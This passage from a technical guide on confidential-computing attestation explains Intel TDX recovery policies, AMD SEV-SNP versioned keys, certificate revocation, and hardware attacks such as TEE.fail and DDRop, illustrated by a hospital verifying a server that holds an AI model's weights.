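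Also on 11 August, Intel (2026) disclosed further flaws in the TDX module, one of them rated high severity. They affect version 1.5.28 and earlier on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons, and version 2.0.16 and earlier on Xeon 6 processors with performance cores. The second server's module, 1.5.24, satisfies recovery 21 but is affected. The server is therefore UpToDate under recovery 21 despite a known high-severity flaw, and "early" will not change that until Intel publishes a list that requires the August fix.

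The hospital doesn't have to wait for that list, because the verifier can set its own minimum security version for the TDX module, provided that Intel raised the version with the fix. Otherwise, the verifier would need to identify the fixed module by its digest, MRSEAM.

### Why Intel waits a year

Scott_R_Intel's post says the different settings exist to give customers choice and flexibility. Intel's Trust Authority documentation adds that they are also needed because a cloud provider takes time to update its entire fleet, and a customer may need to update the workload too. Intel warns that if every verifier applied a recovery on the first day, a service could lose a large share of the users whose machines had not yet received the fixes.

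These burdens are real, but they don't show why the default should be 12 months. In August 2023, Intel made updated collateral available by default after about six to eight weeks. Computer makers do take a while to deliver updates to the BIOS, the firmware that starts the machine. sgx.fail's *How Stuff Gets eXposed* examined six common flaws in SGX, Intel's older technology for protecting part of a program, and found that makers took almost two months to release updates. Some products had fixes before disclosure, while others waited several months. Cloud providers then have to test and install the update, but that still leaves much of the 12 months unexplained.

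Recovery 21 makes the 12 months harder to justify, because it needs only a new TDX module, which some hosts can install without a restart.

The stronger objection is that the grace period helps dishonest operators as well as honest ones. In ordinary computing, an operator who leaves a server unpatched mostly puts its own systems at risk, but attestation exists because the hospital doesn't want to rely on the operator. A dishonest operator who reads the February advisory can leave the old module in place, exploit the published flaw, and keep passing a default verifier for a year, until February 2027.

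The choice also helps only teams that know they have it. A team that installs a verifier and leaves the setting blank accepts the year's delay, perhaps without noticing. Fortanix, which sells confidential-computing software, says it has changed its own verifiers to detect outdated TCB information and urges others to act. Fortanix has a commercial interest, but its advice is sound for a service that handles patient records.

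Intel's Trust Authority applies the stricter rule, using each recovery as soon as Intel publishes it. Its sample token of 16 June 2026 has the status OutOfDate and a TCB date of 14 May 2025. That date fits recovery 19, since Intel releases these updates at about 11 p.m. Pacific time, when it is already the next day in UTC. If the machine was at that level, a verifier on the default setting would probably have reported it as UpToDate on 16 June, because recovery 19 had become "standard" a month earlier.

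### Expiry dates and grace periods

A verifier cannot tell how recent the recovery is from the 30-day expiry date on Intel's collateral. A "standard" list downloaded today is unexpired but still omits the February fixes.

Even on "early", a verifier that downloaded its collateral on 9 February 2026, the day before recovery 21, could have used the old list until 11 March. Intel's 2023 guide recommends keeping old collateral in use as the easiest way to create a grace period. The platform owner downloads it just before the change, updates the machines, and then loads the new collateral into the cache.

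Caching a list for the full 30 days is easy to run, but it gives every relying party that uses the cache the same grace period, whether it is processing public web pages or patient records. A verifier that needs prompt decisions should refresh the cache every day. Intel's terms forbid production systems from fetching collateral for each quote, so they need a cache, but it can replace a list before the 30 days are up.

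Intel's verification library can also accept expired collateral. It returns a warning, which the calling software may ignore. Ignoring it for a few hours during an outage might be reasonable, but always ignoring it removes the protection against a freeze attack. The collateral includes certificate revocation lists, so ignoring the warning would also keep old revocation data in use.

A policy in Trust Authority's documentation accepts a machine if its firmware is current or if the date of its TCB level is less than seven months old. The sample token would fail because its TCB level is dated 14 May 2025, so the seven months ended on 14 December 2025.

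This rule gives operators a different amount of time after each recovery, because the seven months start when Intel certifies the old level, not when it publishes the new fix. A machine at recovery 19's level had about four months to install recovery 20, which came in August 2025, but a machine at recovery 20's level had about one month to install recovery 21. If Intel had waited eight months between recoveries, operators would have had no grace period.

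The sample code also has a misleading comment. It says that the firmware must be current and the date must be recent, but the code accepts a machine if either is true. The code matches Intel's explanation of the policy. If an engineer changed the code to match the comment, the verifier would start to reject fully patched machines seven months after their last certification.

A better grace period starts on the day Intel publishes the fix. The verifier first checks the quote against the newest recovery. If the result is OutOfDate, it checks the same quote against the previous recovery, and accepts the machine only if the quote passes that check and the newest recovery is less than, say, 60 days old. For recovery 21, operators would have had until 11 April 2026 to install the fix. It may be better for the key service to allow no grace period, because it cannot take back a decryption key after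 a machine has used it.

### When a fix appears in the evidence

An operator can install a fix and still fail attestation, because some updates change the reported version only after a restart. Intel uses these codes for the main cases:

| Code | What the operator installs | What makes the fix appear |
|---|---|---|
| TDX_M | A new TDX module | The update itself, if the host can preserve running virtual machines; otherwise a warm reset |
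| MCU_OSPL_TDX_TCBR | Microcode that the operating system loads | The same |
| MCU_OSPL_SGX_TCBR | Microcode that the operating system loads | Stopping all SGX enclaves, updating their security version and starting them again; otherwise a warm reset |
| MCU_BIOS_TCBR | A BIOS with new microcode | A restart with the new BIOS |
| ACM_BIOS | A BIOS with new signed startup code from Intel | A cold reset |
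| SGX_E | A new version of one of Intel's own enclaves | Reloading that enclave |

A warm reset restarts the machine without cutting the power, unlike a cold reset. If a host doesn't support the runtime microcode updates in the table and a warm reset isn't feasible, the operator has to install a new BIOS.

Of the two recent recoveries, Recovery 21 requires the example service's operator to update only the TDX module. Recovery 20 also requires a BIOS with new microcode, so the operator has to move the hospital's traffic elsewhere and restart the server.

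Installing a BIOS fix and restarting may not be enough to prove that a machine has the fix. The platform also has to register with Intel again, and the operator has to fetch certificates for the new security level, or the machine cannot produce quotes that show that level. If a server with several processors has not sent Intel its updated platform information, Intel's service may return no certificate for the new level. The verifier also needs new collateral.

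The TDX module can be updated at runtime, and the Linux kernel documentation's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* describes two version fields in the quote. TEE_TCB_SVN gives the level when the virtual machine started and doesn't change. TEE_TCB_SVN_2 gives the level of the module running now.

Suppose the service's virtual machine started in January with a vulnerable module, and the operator updated the module in March. A verifier that reads only the launch field will treat the machine as unpatched until the virtual machine restarts, while one that reads only the current field will detect the fix but miss the two months before it, when an attacker could have read the memory or altered the software. The hospital might accept the current field alone for a few days so that the operator can restart the virtual machine without interrupting the service. The key service should require both fields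 to meet the minimum before it releases a new key.

A runtime update loads the new module into memory but doesn't change the copy in the BIOS, so the old module returns at the next restart unless the host loads the new one again. An unplanned restart could therefore return a patched server to its January level. New evidence will show this if the verifier requests it after every restart. The host's update log also limits consecutive runtime updates. When the log is full, the operator has to restart the host before installing another.

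### Errors in Intel's lists and software

A strict verifier depends on Intel's newest data, but at least one list Intel published was too strict. Scott_R_Intel explains in *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update* that after mid-May 2025, the lists for recovery 19 required a BIOS update for some processors that needed only a runtime microcode update. Intel planned to correct the first of these lists on 8 August, about 12 weeks later. An operator with an affected Ice Lake server could install the fix Intel had specified and still not get the best verification result.

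The error affected only verifiers that had requested "early" or recovery 19 by number. It is a fair argument for waiting weeks, but not a year, before enforcing a new list. A verifier's owner can run the new list alongside the old one for a few days, see which machines would fail, and investigate why.

Intel corrected the collateral without starting a new recovery, so verdicts could change again while the recovery number stayed the same. Operators had to fetch new certificates and refresh their caches. The verifier's records should include the list's digest, because "recovery 19" alone doesn't identify which version of the list produced a result.

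Intel's verification library had the opposite problem and left out some security advisories. In an example Intel gave in November 2024, the library returned five advisory numbers for an out-of-date machine when it should have returned seven, omitting INTEL-SA-01036 and INTEL-SA-01099. On the affected fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons, the fix for both was a new TDX module, so an operator working from the list of five could have overlooked that update. The problem continued with recovery 20. Intel said the problem did not affect the status or the TCB date.

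A policy that relies on advisory numbers could still accept a vulnerable machine. Trust Authority's documentation includes a sample policy that rejects any machine with a forbidden advisory and another that accepts a machine only if all its advisories are on an approved list. If the library drops INTEL-SA-01099, a machine with that flaw passes the first policy because the forbidden number is absent, and it can pass the second for the same reason. Advisory numbers are useful for explaining a rejection or narrowing an exception, but a policy should check the status first.

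Intel fixed the omission in version 1.24 of its attestation software at the end of 2025. In August 2026, Intel (2026) published an advisory about versions 1.14 to 1.23 omitting security-relevant information, probably the same fault. On the same day, Intel (2026) disclosed a more serious flaw in the verification library. It affects versions 1.20 to 1.24, scores 8.9 out of 10 for severity, and may let an attacker defeat measurement checks over the network. A verifier that had upgraded to 1.24 to get complete advisory lists therefore had to upgrade again, to at least 1.25.

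This flaw is on the verifier's side, so no quote from the example service would reveal it. The verifier's owner has to track the library's version separately.

### Processors that Intel no longer supports

A machine can also go out of date because Intel has stopped looking for flaws in it. Intel sets two dates for each product. After the end of servicing updates, general customers no longer receive fixes, although Intel may sell extended support. After the end of servicing lifetime, Intel no longer assesses the product for vulnerabilities.

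The verifier receives these dates at the next recovery. The list for the processor then includes INTEL-DOC-10000 after the first date or INTEL-DOC-10001 after the second. Once INTEL-DOC-10001 is listed, the machine cannot get UpToDate or any other positive status, and no update will change that. Intel notes that this timing assumes the verifier uses "early" or the newest recovery number. On "standard", the change should arrive up to a year later.

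Even on "early", a processor can stay UpToDate after Intel stops checking it for new flaws. If support ends in March and the next recovery comes in August, this gap can last five months. The operator should keep a list of support dates and replace or retire servers before those dates. A policy that searches only for identifiers beginning with INTEL-SA will miss both notices.

### AMD's version numbers

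AMD's SEV-SNP gives the verifier version numbers but no signed list of statuses to compare them with. The attestation report contains several sets of version numbers, each covering components such as the boot loader, the SEV-SNP firmware and the microcode.

- The current version is what the machine is running now.
- The committed version is the lowest to which the operator can return. After installing new firmware, an operator can test it first and commit to it later.
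- The reported version is the one that the machine uses for attestation. The operator can keep it below the current version, for instance until the whole fleet has the update.
- The launch version is what the machine was running when the virtual machine started.

The reported version determines the signing key. Each AMD processor contains a secret, and the machine derives its key, called the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key, from that secret and the version numbers. Older firmware must not be able to compute a newer version's key. A chain of hashes can achieve this. For a single component:

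K(23) = H( K(24) )

H is a one-way hash function. Firmware 24 starts with K(24) and can hash it to get K(23), so it can still report version 23 if the operator wants it to. Firmware 23 starts with K(23) and would have to reverse H to find K(24).

AMD issues a separate certificate for each combination of chip and firmware versions. If firmware version 23 produces a report that lists its version as 24, the verifier fetches the certificate for 24, and the signature check fails because the machine signed with the key for 23. Anyone who extracts the chip secret can get around this protection by deriving the key for any version.

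The versioned key proves the firmware version, but AMD's certificate for version 23 remains valid after AMD releases version 24. A verifier that checks the signature but sets no minimum version will therefore accept both.

### Setting minimum versions for AMD

Researchers at Google found that AMD processors did not properly check microcode signatures (CVE-2024-56161), so a host administrator could load malicious microcode and break the protection of an SEV-SNP virtual machine. AMD disclosed the flaw in February 2025 in bulletin AMD-SB-3019, which lists the fixed versions for each processor family. A verifier can use these as the minimum versions it accepts.

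New microcode fixes the vulnerability, but some platforms also need new SEV firmware before a report can show that the fix is installed. The operator has to update the BIOS and restart. The verifier's owner has to copy the minimum versions from the bulletin into the policy, with a separate entry for each component in each processor family.

A patched AMD host can fail the new minimum for reasons that have nothing to do with an attack. One Red Hat report describes a host that still reported version 23 instead of 24 after the update. The other version fields help to find the cause in a case like this:

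| Current | Committed | Reported | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 23 | 23 | The machine is not running the new firmware | Check the BIOS and firmware files, then restart |
| 24 | 23 | 23 | The operator has not committed the update | Commit it |
| 24 | 24 | 23 | The operator has set a lower reported version | Raise the reported version |

The verifier should reject the reports in the second and third rows, even though their current version is 24. The machine signed both with the key for version 23, which firmware 23 also has. If a flaw in firmware 23 lets an attacker forge a report, the attacker can write 24 in the current field and the signature will still be valid.

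Fabricked, an attack published in 2026 as CVE-2025-54510, lets a malicious host obtain forged attestation reports from vulnerable AMD machines. The launch measurement in such a report may match the hospital's reference value even though the virtual machine is running something else. A nonce doesn't help, because the attacker can obtain a new forged report for each request.

AMD fixes the vulnerability with a firmware update, and the versioned key lets a remote verifier check for it. Vulnerable firmware can put false measurements in a report, but it cannot sign as the fixed version without that version's key. The verifier should therefore raise the minimum version it accepts to the fixed one. It should also reassess stored reports from before the update, since it cannot tell which are genuine. These steps assume that AMD raised a security version with the fix. Otherwise, reports from the old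 and new firmware look alike, so the owner should check the bulletin for the version that a report will show.

AMD's approach leaves more work to the verifier's owner. Nobody signs a new status for an old AMD machine, and a policy last edited in 2024 will still accept firmware from 2024. The owner can put an expiry date on the table of minimum firmware versions, so that someone has to read AMD's recent bulletins and sign the table again each month.

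### A rule for each maker

For a TDX machine, the hospital's verifier could apply this rule:

1. Accept collateral only if Intel's signature is valid, the collateral has not expired, and its recovery number is the newest that Intel has published.
2. Accept UpToDate. Accept SWHardeningNeeded or a configuration warning only for virtual machine images and hosts on which someone has confirmed the required changes.
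3. If the status is OutOfDate, judge the quote against the previous recovery. Accept it for up to 60 days after the newest recovery's publication if it passes there, unless the owner has marked one of the missing fixes as urgent.
4. Reject a TDX module below the owner's own minimum, which may be higher than Intel's current list requires.

On 4 December 2026, the server without the February fixes fails this rule because the 60 days ended in April. If Intel had begun recovery 22 on 10 November, a server at recovery 21's level would pass until 9 January 2027. The server at recovery 20's level would still fail, because the previous recovery would then be 21.

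For an SEV-SNP machine, the order of the checks matters:

1. Fetch the certificate for this chip and its reported versions, and check the signature.
2. Compare each component of the reported version with the minimum for that processor family.
3. Require the committed version to meet the same minimums, so that the operator cannot go back to vulnerable firmware after the check.
4. Before releasing a key, require the launch version to meet them as well.

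The verifier should not rely on the committed or launch version until the report has passed the first two checks, because vulnerable firmware could report false values for both. The key service should skip the 60-day allowance in the Intel rule and give AMD machines no grace period. The hospital can allow AMD operators 60 days for ordinary fixes by waiting that long after a bulletin to raise its minimum versions. It should raise them immediately for a flaw like Fabricked, because the other fields in the report can't be trusted unless the firmware meets the new minimum.

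## Revoking keys and certificates, and what to do when a hardware key is stolen

Requiring a minimum firmware version does not stop a thief who has the signing key of an up-to-date machine, because the thief can sign whatever evidence the verifier expects. The verifier has to reject the key itself, so someone must notice the theft and have a way to tell the verifier.

### Revocation lists and online checks

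Evidence comes with a chain of certificates. The first certifies the machine's key, the next certifies the key of the authority that issued the first, and so on up to a root key that the verifier already trusts. An authority can revoke a certificate before it expires by adding it to a published revocation list or by reporting it as revoked when a verifier asks about it.

A revocation list works as follows:

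1. The authority adds the certificate's serial number to the list, with the date and often a reason.
2. It signs the list, which also states when the next one is due.
3. The verifier downloads the list, checks the signature and dates, and keeps a copy.
4. For each piece of evidence, the verifier looks up the serial number of every certificate below the root.

With the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), the verifier asks about certificates when it needs to know:

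1. The verifier sends the certificate's issuer and serial number to a server called a responder, usually with a nonce.
2. The responder answers "good", "revoked" or "unknown", adds the time, and signs the answer.
3. The verifier checks the signature, the responder's authority to answer, and the nonce.

A single certificate revocation list covers every machine and can be checked offline, but the verifier misses new revocations until it downloads the next list. OCSP can reveal a revocation within seconds, but each check depends on the maker's server. Passing either check shows only that the authority hasn't revoked the certificate, so if a thief has a GPU's key and nobody has told NVIDIA, OCSP will still return "good".

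### What Intel, AMD and NVIDIA can revoke

Intel revokes keys and certificates through signed lists. Its root key signs a list that can revoke an issuing authority or the key that signs Intel's firmware lists. Each issuing authority signs its own list for the machines it has certified, so Intel can exclude a single server. A server has a separate certificate for each security level, so after a theft Intel would have to revoke every certificate whose key the thief might have.

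AMD also publishes revocation lists, but they probably can't exclude a single processor. AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) describes a root key and an intermediate key for each processor family. The intermediate key signs the chips' certificates, but only the root key has a certificate that permits it to sign revocation lists. AMD creates each chip certificate on request, does not store it, and always gives it the serial number zero. A revocation list identifies certificates by issuer and serial number, so an entry for number zero would match every chip in the family. Revoking the intermediate key would also exclude the whole family, and for the processors code-named Genoa it would exclude the Siena line too, because Siena uses the same keys.

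AMD would achieve little by refusing to issue new certificates for a stolen chip's identifier, because a chip certificate is valid for seven years and the thief can keep using a copy of the existing one until it expires.

NVIDIA's verifier uses OCSP to check three certificate chains for revocation, one each for the GPU's report, the driver manifest and the VBIOS manifest. NVIDIA can therefore revoke a manifest signer without revoking any GPU.

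| | Intel | AMD | NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Revocation lists | One revocation list per processor family | OCSP |
| Who signs | The root key and each issuing authority | The family's root key | NVIDIA's responder |
| Can revoke one device | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
| Can revoke an issuing authority | Yes | Yes, but this excludes every chip in the family | Yes |
| Can revoke the signer of reference data | Yes, for firmware lists | AMD signs no such list | Yes, for driver and VBIOS manifests separately |
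| When the verifier sees it | At its next download | At its next download | At its next check, if the reply is new |

### Why a revocation reply needs its own nonce

Suppose a thief extracts an H100's signing key, and NVIDIA revokes the GPU's certificate on 10 March. The thief has saved NVIDIA's signed OCSP response from 9 March, which gave the certificate's status as "good". On 11 March the verifier sends a nonce, and the thief signs a new GPU report that contains it. If the thief can also intercept the verifier's OCSP request and return the saved response, the verifier receives a current report and a "good" status with a genuine NVIDIA signature. The verifier can't use the nonce in the GPU report to tell how old the OCSP response is, because NVIDIA's responder never received that nonce.

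The verifier therefore needs to send a second nonce in the OCSP request. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* documents the findings that NVIDIA's verifiers put in their results. In version 3.0, a policy can require all of the following for each chain:

- `x-nvidia-cert-status` is "valid".
- `x-nvidia-cert-ocsp-status` is "good".
- `x-nvidia-cert-ocsp-response-valid` is true, which means that the responder's signature is valid and the verifier trusts the responder.
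- `x-nvidia-cert-ocsp-nonce-matches` is true for every certificate in the chain.

A server with eight GPUs has 24 chains and so 96 of these conditions. Writing the policy as a loop is safer than listing them by hand, which could leave one out.

Version 2.0 has no claim for the OCSP nonce. It has a single true-or-false value for each chain, which combines revocation with expiry and other checks. A relying party cannot tell from version 2.0 results whether the verifier tested the age of the OCSP reply.

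An authority can also put a certificate on hold, a suspension it may later lift. According to NVIDIA, the claim `x-nvidia-attestation-warning` indicates a hold. The policy should check this claim explicitly, in case a hold does not change the overall result. The key service should treat a hold as a revocation.

### When the status service does not answer

A verifier that gets no reply has to refuse the machine, known as failing closed, or accept it, known as failing open.

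If a verifier fails open, accepting a certificate when it can't check the revocation status, the suspected attacker can bypass revocation by blocking the check. When the verification software runs inside the operator's virtual machine, all its traffic passes through the host, so whoever controls the host can drop the OCSP requests. A verifier running elsewhere is harder to cut off, but OCSP error messages such as "try later" are unsigned, so anyone on the network path can forge one.

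Failing closed means that an outage at NVIDIA would also cause one at the hospital. The key service could not start new machines. Attestation results in the example last five minutes, so the hospital would also stop sending records to the running machines within that time.

As a compromise, the verifier can keep the last signed reply and accept it up to a fixed age. Suppose it renews its stored replies every hour and accepts each one until it is six hours old. A five-hour outage then does not interrupt verification, because the stored reply was at most an hour old when the outage began. An attacker who blocks the service can hide a revocation for at most six hours.

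The key service and the hospital can reasonably choose differently:

| Reply | Key service | Hospital's verifier |
|---|---|---|
| None, or an unsigned error | Refuse | Accept a stored "good" reply up to six hours old |
| "Unknown" | Refuse | Refuse |
| "Good", with the wrong nonce | Refuse and alert the owner | Treat as no reply and alert the owner |
| "Revoked", including a hold | Refuse | Refuse, and discard stored replies |

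The difference in the first row reflects how much harm a mistake could do. Starting a machine six hours late is an inconvenience, but a thief who gets the model's key can keep the weights.

### Old lists in caches and at air-gapped sites

For Intel machines, the verifier often gets revocation lists from a cache that the machine's operator runs, so a dishonest operator can keep supplying an old one until it expires. The verifier should check each list's number and date, as with lists of model releases, and the verifier's owner can set a shorter maximum age than Intel allows.

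Delays from successive caches can add up. If a site's cache keeps OCSP replies for 24 hours and the verifier keeps its copy for another 12, a revocation can stay hidden for 36 hours. To prevent this, the verifier should measure a reply's age from when the responder signed it, not from when its copy arrived.

An air-gapped site has no connection to outside networks, but NVIDIA's verifier contacts NVIDIA for manifests and certificate status even when it runs on site. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, a product for such sites that stores this data locally. A reply cached yesterday cannot contain a nonce that the verifier chooses today, so the site has to rely on an age limit instead of a nonce, and it needs a correct clock to apply that limit.

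If staff bring in new data every Monday and NVIDIA revokes a GPU's certificate on Tuesday, the site will keep accepting that GPU for six days. More frequent imports shorten this delay, but the site also needs a way to get urgent news. For instance, the verifier's owner could appoint someone to take phone calls about revocations and add the affected devices to a local block list.

### TEE.fail

Prompt revocation checks only help if the maker revokes something. After three recent attacks on confidential-computing hardware, relying parties could not count on that.

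Researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix disclosed the TEE.fail attack in October 2025. They placed a circuit board called an interposer between a server's processor and its memory to observe the encrypted traffic. According to The Hacker News (2025), the equipment costs under $1,000 and works on DDR5, the type of memory in current servers. A news report quoted in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) says the attack takes three minutes and also requires control of the operating system's kernel.

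The researchers extracted cryptographic keys from Intel TDX and from AMD SEV-SNP, even with Ciphertext Hiding, an AMD defence against observation of encrypted memory. Shen and Qin (2026) note in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* that the Intel keys included a complete provisioning certification key. This key certifies the key that signs a machine's quotes, so a thief can use it to certify their own signing key and produce quotes on any computer.

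The theft also undermines GPU attestation, as SecurityWeek reported. In the example service, the thief could run an ordinary program on an unprotected computer with a genuine H100. The GPU would produce a genuine report, and the thief would include its hash in a forged TDX quote, as the real startup program does in a genuine quote. Every nonce and digest would match, but nothing would protect the weights or the patient records from the thief.

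Neither AMD nor Intel offered a fix. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that AMD plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons and Xeon 6 as affected, and maintains Intel's earlier position that such attacks are out of scope. Intel did not plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, for the attacks that preceded TEE.fail.

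New firmware might give a machine a new certification key, but someone with an interposer could probably extract that one too. Removing the interposer doesn't undo a past theft. In a question on Intel's forum, *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK*, Elod points out that someone could steal a processor's key months or years before the processor enters service, for example if the chip is second-hand, and use the key later.

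### The chip secret in AMD's Milan processors

AMD's versioned keys are supposed to limit the damage from flawed firmware, since old firmware cannot compute the key for a newer version. Shen and Qin defeated this protection on Milan, the first generation of AMD server processors with SEV-SNP, by extracting the chip secret from which a processor derives all its versioned keys. The attacker needs control of the host and of the storage chip that holds its firmware, but the attack runs entirely in software and doesn't require opening the server.

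In Milan's design, each of three firmware components has a version from 0 to 255, and the processor starts with the secret and hashes downwards from the top version. Reaching version 24 of one component takes 255 − 24 = 231 hashes. A thief with the secret can reach any combination of the three components' versions in fewer than 800 hashes, which takes an ordinary computer about a millisecond. If the verifier's owner raises the minimum version from 24 to 25, the thief can still reach it, with one fewer hash.

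The thief can even sign reports as if they came from firmware that AMD hasn't released. AMD's specification lets customers fetch certificates for future versions so that they can prepare for an update, though it also lists an error for versions above the latest. A verifier should reject versions that AMD hasn't announced, but a thief can avoid this check by using an announced version.

AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), published on 12 May, covers the first stage of the attack, in which the attacker runs unauthorised firmware on the chip's security processor. AMD calls this a legacy attack that it mitigated in 2021 and says it isn't possible on firmware from MilanPI 1.0.0.3 onwards. Shen and Qin had separately reported the extraction of the secret on 8 April. They say AMD replied on 29 April that no action seemed necessary, because the attacker must first exploit a vulnerability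 that AMD had already disclosed.

That reply does not address the main problem. According to Shen and Qin, the permanent startup code in these processors has no rollback protection, so an attacker can reinstall the vulnerable firmware. AMD's 2021 fix for SEV-SNP customers relied on the verifier noticing the old version number, but someone who has the chip secret can sign with any version number.

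Firmware updates cannot replace the secret, which is stored in fuses on the chip. Shen and Qin's proposed repairs include better write protection for those fuses and a different way to derive keys. Both would mostly help future processors, since they involve the hardware or the permanent startup code.

The researchers demonstrated the attack on one model, the EPYC 7413, and claim the result only for Milan. They also published working attack code, so a verifier's owner shouldn't assume that only researchers will use it. Someone who rents only a virtual machine would normally lack the access the attack requires. The cloud provider has that access, and a customer who rents a whole server might.

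A hospital that distrusts whoever controls the host should therefore refuse all Milan processors. Its policy can identify them by the product name in AMD's chip certificates, such as "Milan-B0".

AMD also lets cloud providers sign reports with a key that they load onto the processor over a channel that the versioned key protects. Shen and Qin say that the loaded key inherits the versioned key's security, so a stolen chip secret may expose it. A policy that checks only for chip certificates could miss reports signed with a loaded key. The verifier's owner should either reject such reports or find out from the provider which processors use the key.

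### DDRop and the freshness of memory

In September 2026, researchers from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google disclosed DDRop, another interposer attack (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, *DDRop*, 2026). TEE.fail only observes memory traffic, while DDRop interferes with it. The researchers built a board that makes the memory discard selected writes without the processor detecting it, so the processor then reads the old contents as if they were new. The parts cost $159 per system when the researchers bought enough for ten, excluding labour and development.

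The attack works because TDX and SEV-SNP encrypt memory without checking that it is fresh, meaning that every read returns the last value written. Old encrypted data still decrypts correctly, so the processor cannot detect that a later write is missing. De Meulemeester and colleagues say the makers left out the freshness guarantee so that encryption could handle large cloud workloads.

A nonce shows that evidence is fresh, but it cannot make up for stale memory. On TDX, the researchers started their own virtual machine and replaced its launch measurement, MRTD, with that of a trusted workload. When the virtual machine requested a report, the genuine TDX module supplied a valid one containing the false measurement. That report could be less than a second old and include both the verifier's nonce and a value tied to the hospital's connection.

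A forged MRTD would also defeat the example service's other measurements. The runtime registers are trustworthy only because the measured firmware starts the recording correctly. An attacker who controls the software from the first instruction can extend those registers with the digests that the genuine image would have recorded, including the digest of the model's weights. The key service would then release the model's key to the attacker.

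The researchers also switched another customer's virtual machine into debug mode, copied its memory and restored its original state, so that its attestation showed no change. Each attempt had a 50% chance of success, and the attack worked only in TDX's default memory-protection mode. Intel had recommended the stronger mode, cryptographic integrity, as additional protection after the earlier interposer attacks. De Meulemeester and colleagues found that attackers would still be able to forge the measurement of their own virtual machine in that mode, so the key service remains exposed in either mode.

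The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that, according to the researchers, DDRop is the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system. Its effect on AMD is more limited. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, which summarizes The Hacker News' coverage, reports that Intel and AMD acknowledged the findings but consider the attack outside their threat models, and that a simple software patch isn't feasible.

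| | TEE.fail | Milan key extraction | DDRop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed | October 2025 | May 2026 | September 2026 |
| Access | Physical, plus control of the host | Control of the host and its firmware | Brief physical, plus control of the host |
| What the attacker gets | Attestation keys | The secret behind every versioned key | Forged TDX measurements; on TDX's default mode, other customers' memory |
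| Maker's response | Out of scope | No action; depends on a known flaw | Out of scope, according to SC Media |
| Would a higher version number repair it? | Probably not, because the attack can be repeated | No | No, because the hardware does not check memory freshness |

### The dispute over physical access

The makers can point to documents that they published before the attacks. Intel cites a 2021 publication on its memory encryption. Intel says the encryption gives limited confidentiality, and no integrity or replay protection, against an attacker with physical access. AMD cites a table in its SEV-SNP technical paper. It had referred to the same table a month before TEE.fail in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), where it declined to fix a different physical attack. In a review of TDX 1.5, Google describes the main threat as a malicious or compromised host, and the components it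 lists are software and firmware such as the hypervisor, the operating system and the BIOS.

The makers also have a practical argument against revocation. An interposer can work on any server of an affected type, and the maker cannot tell which servers have been attacked. Revoking every server of that type would shut down thousands of honest services. Raising the security version would not help a verifier identify the attacked servers, because they can install the update too.

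De Meulemeester and colleagues reply that confidential computing is supposed to protect data even from the cloud provider. The provider's technicians can open its servers, suppliers can tamper with them in transit, and law enforcement or governments can compel access. *TEE.fail*, Georgia Tech's page on that attack, similarly describes the appeal of TEEs as privacy and integrity for people who upload data to servers they do not control. A hospital that read such promises might well not have looked for the table in AMD's technical paper.

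Both sides describe the documents fairly, but who has physical access to the machine matters more to a relying party. The example service's operator rents its server, so it can't insert an interposer without help from someone at the cloud provider. If the hospital mainly distrusts the operator, TDX still gives it substantial protection. If the operator owned the server and kept it in its own building, the hospital would lose much of what it wanted from attestation, because physical attacks are excluded.

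The makers' position also affects verifiers that don't know about the dispute. If Intel considers an attack out of scope, it may not start a TCB recovery for it, in which case the firmware status stays UpToDate. A hospital that follows every rule in Intel's collateral will then keep accepting the affected machines, and its verification results will contain no warning.

A hardware maker may release a fix for an attack it considers out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a physical attack that AMD places outside its threat model, but AMD released firmware mitigations for it in December 2025. The bulletin lists a platform information bit next to the firmware versions, apparently so that a verifier can confirm that the mitigation is active. Verifier owners should therefore also read makers' bulletins on out-of-scope attacks.

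### A response procedure for the example service

Suppose that on 20 November 2026, a technician at the cloud provider finds an unfamiliar board under a memory module in the example service's server. The last inspection, on 2 November, found nothing unusual. The evidence doesn't show whether anyone used the board to extract keys or to forge measurements, so everyone involved should assume that both happened.

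The makers support only parts of the response:

| Step | What the makers supply | What they do not supply |
|---|---|---|
| Identify affected devices | Device identifiers in signed certificates | A field in the evidence that reveals an interposer or a copied key |
| Block them | Revocation of single devices by Intel and NVIDIA, if they agree to it | Apparently, a way to revoke a single AMD chip |
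| Rotate secrets | Nothing; the developer, operator and hospital do this | A way to recall weights or records that a thief has already decrypted |
| Withdraw past results | Nothing; this depends on the verifier's records | A date for the theft |
| Re-admit devices | New certificates after ordinary firmware updates | An answer to Elod's question about leaked Intel keys; a new secret for Milan chips |

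The verifier's owner first searches the stored evidence for the platform identifier in the server's Intel certificate. A quote from an unfamiliar network address, or one listing firmware the operator never installed, suggests that someone is using a copied key elsewhere. The owner should also search for other servers that the same person could have reached and, if the board might have arrived with the server, for the rest of that delivery. Finding nothing doesn't rule out a theft, because the thief may not have used the key yet.

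The owner then adds the platform identifier to a local block list, without waiting for Intel. Blocking only one certificate's serial number would leave the server's other certificates usable. The verifier has to read the identifier from the Intel-signed certificate, because a thief can write anything in the quote. The equivalent identifier is the hardware identifier in the chip's certificate for an AMD machine, and the `ueid` claim for a GPU. No one has shown that TEE.fail or DDRop extracts a GPU's own key, but the H100 should stay out of service until someone has examined it.

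The hospital discards its stored results for the server and closes its connections. The operator should also ask Intel to revoke the server's certificates, because other companies' verifiers don't use this block list and would still accept the stolen key.

Only after the block is in place should anyone issue new secrets. If the developer changed the model's key first, the thief could use a forged quote to get the new one. The secrets to replace include:

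- the key that decrypts the model's weights;
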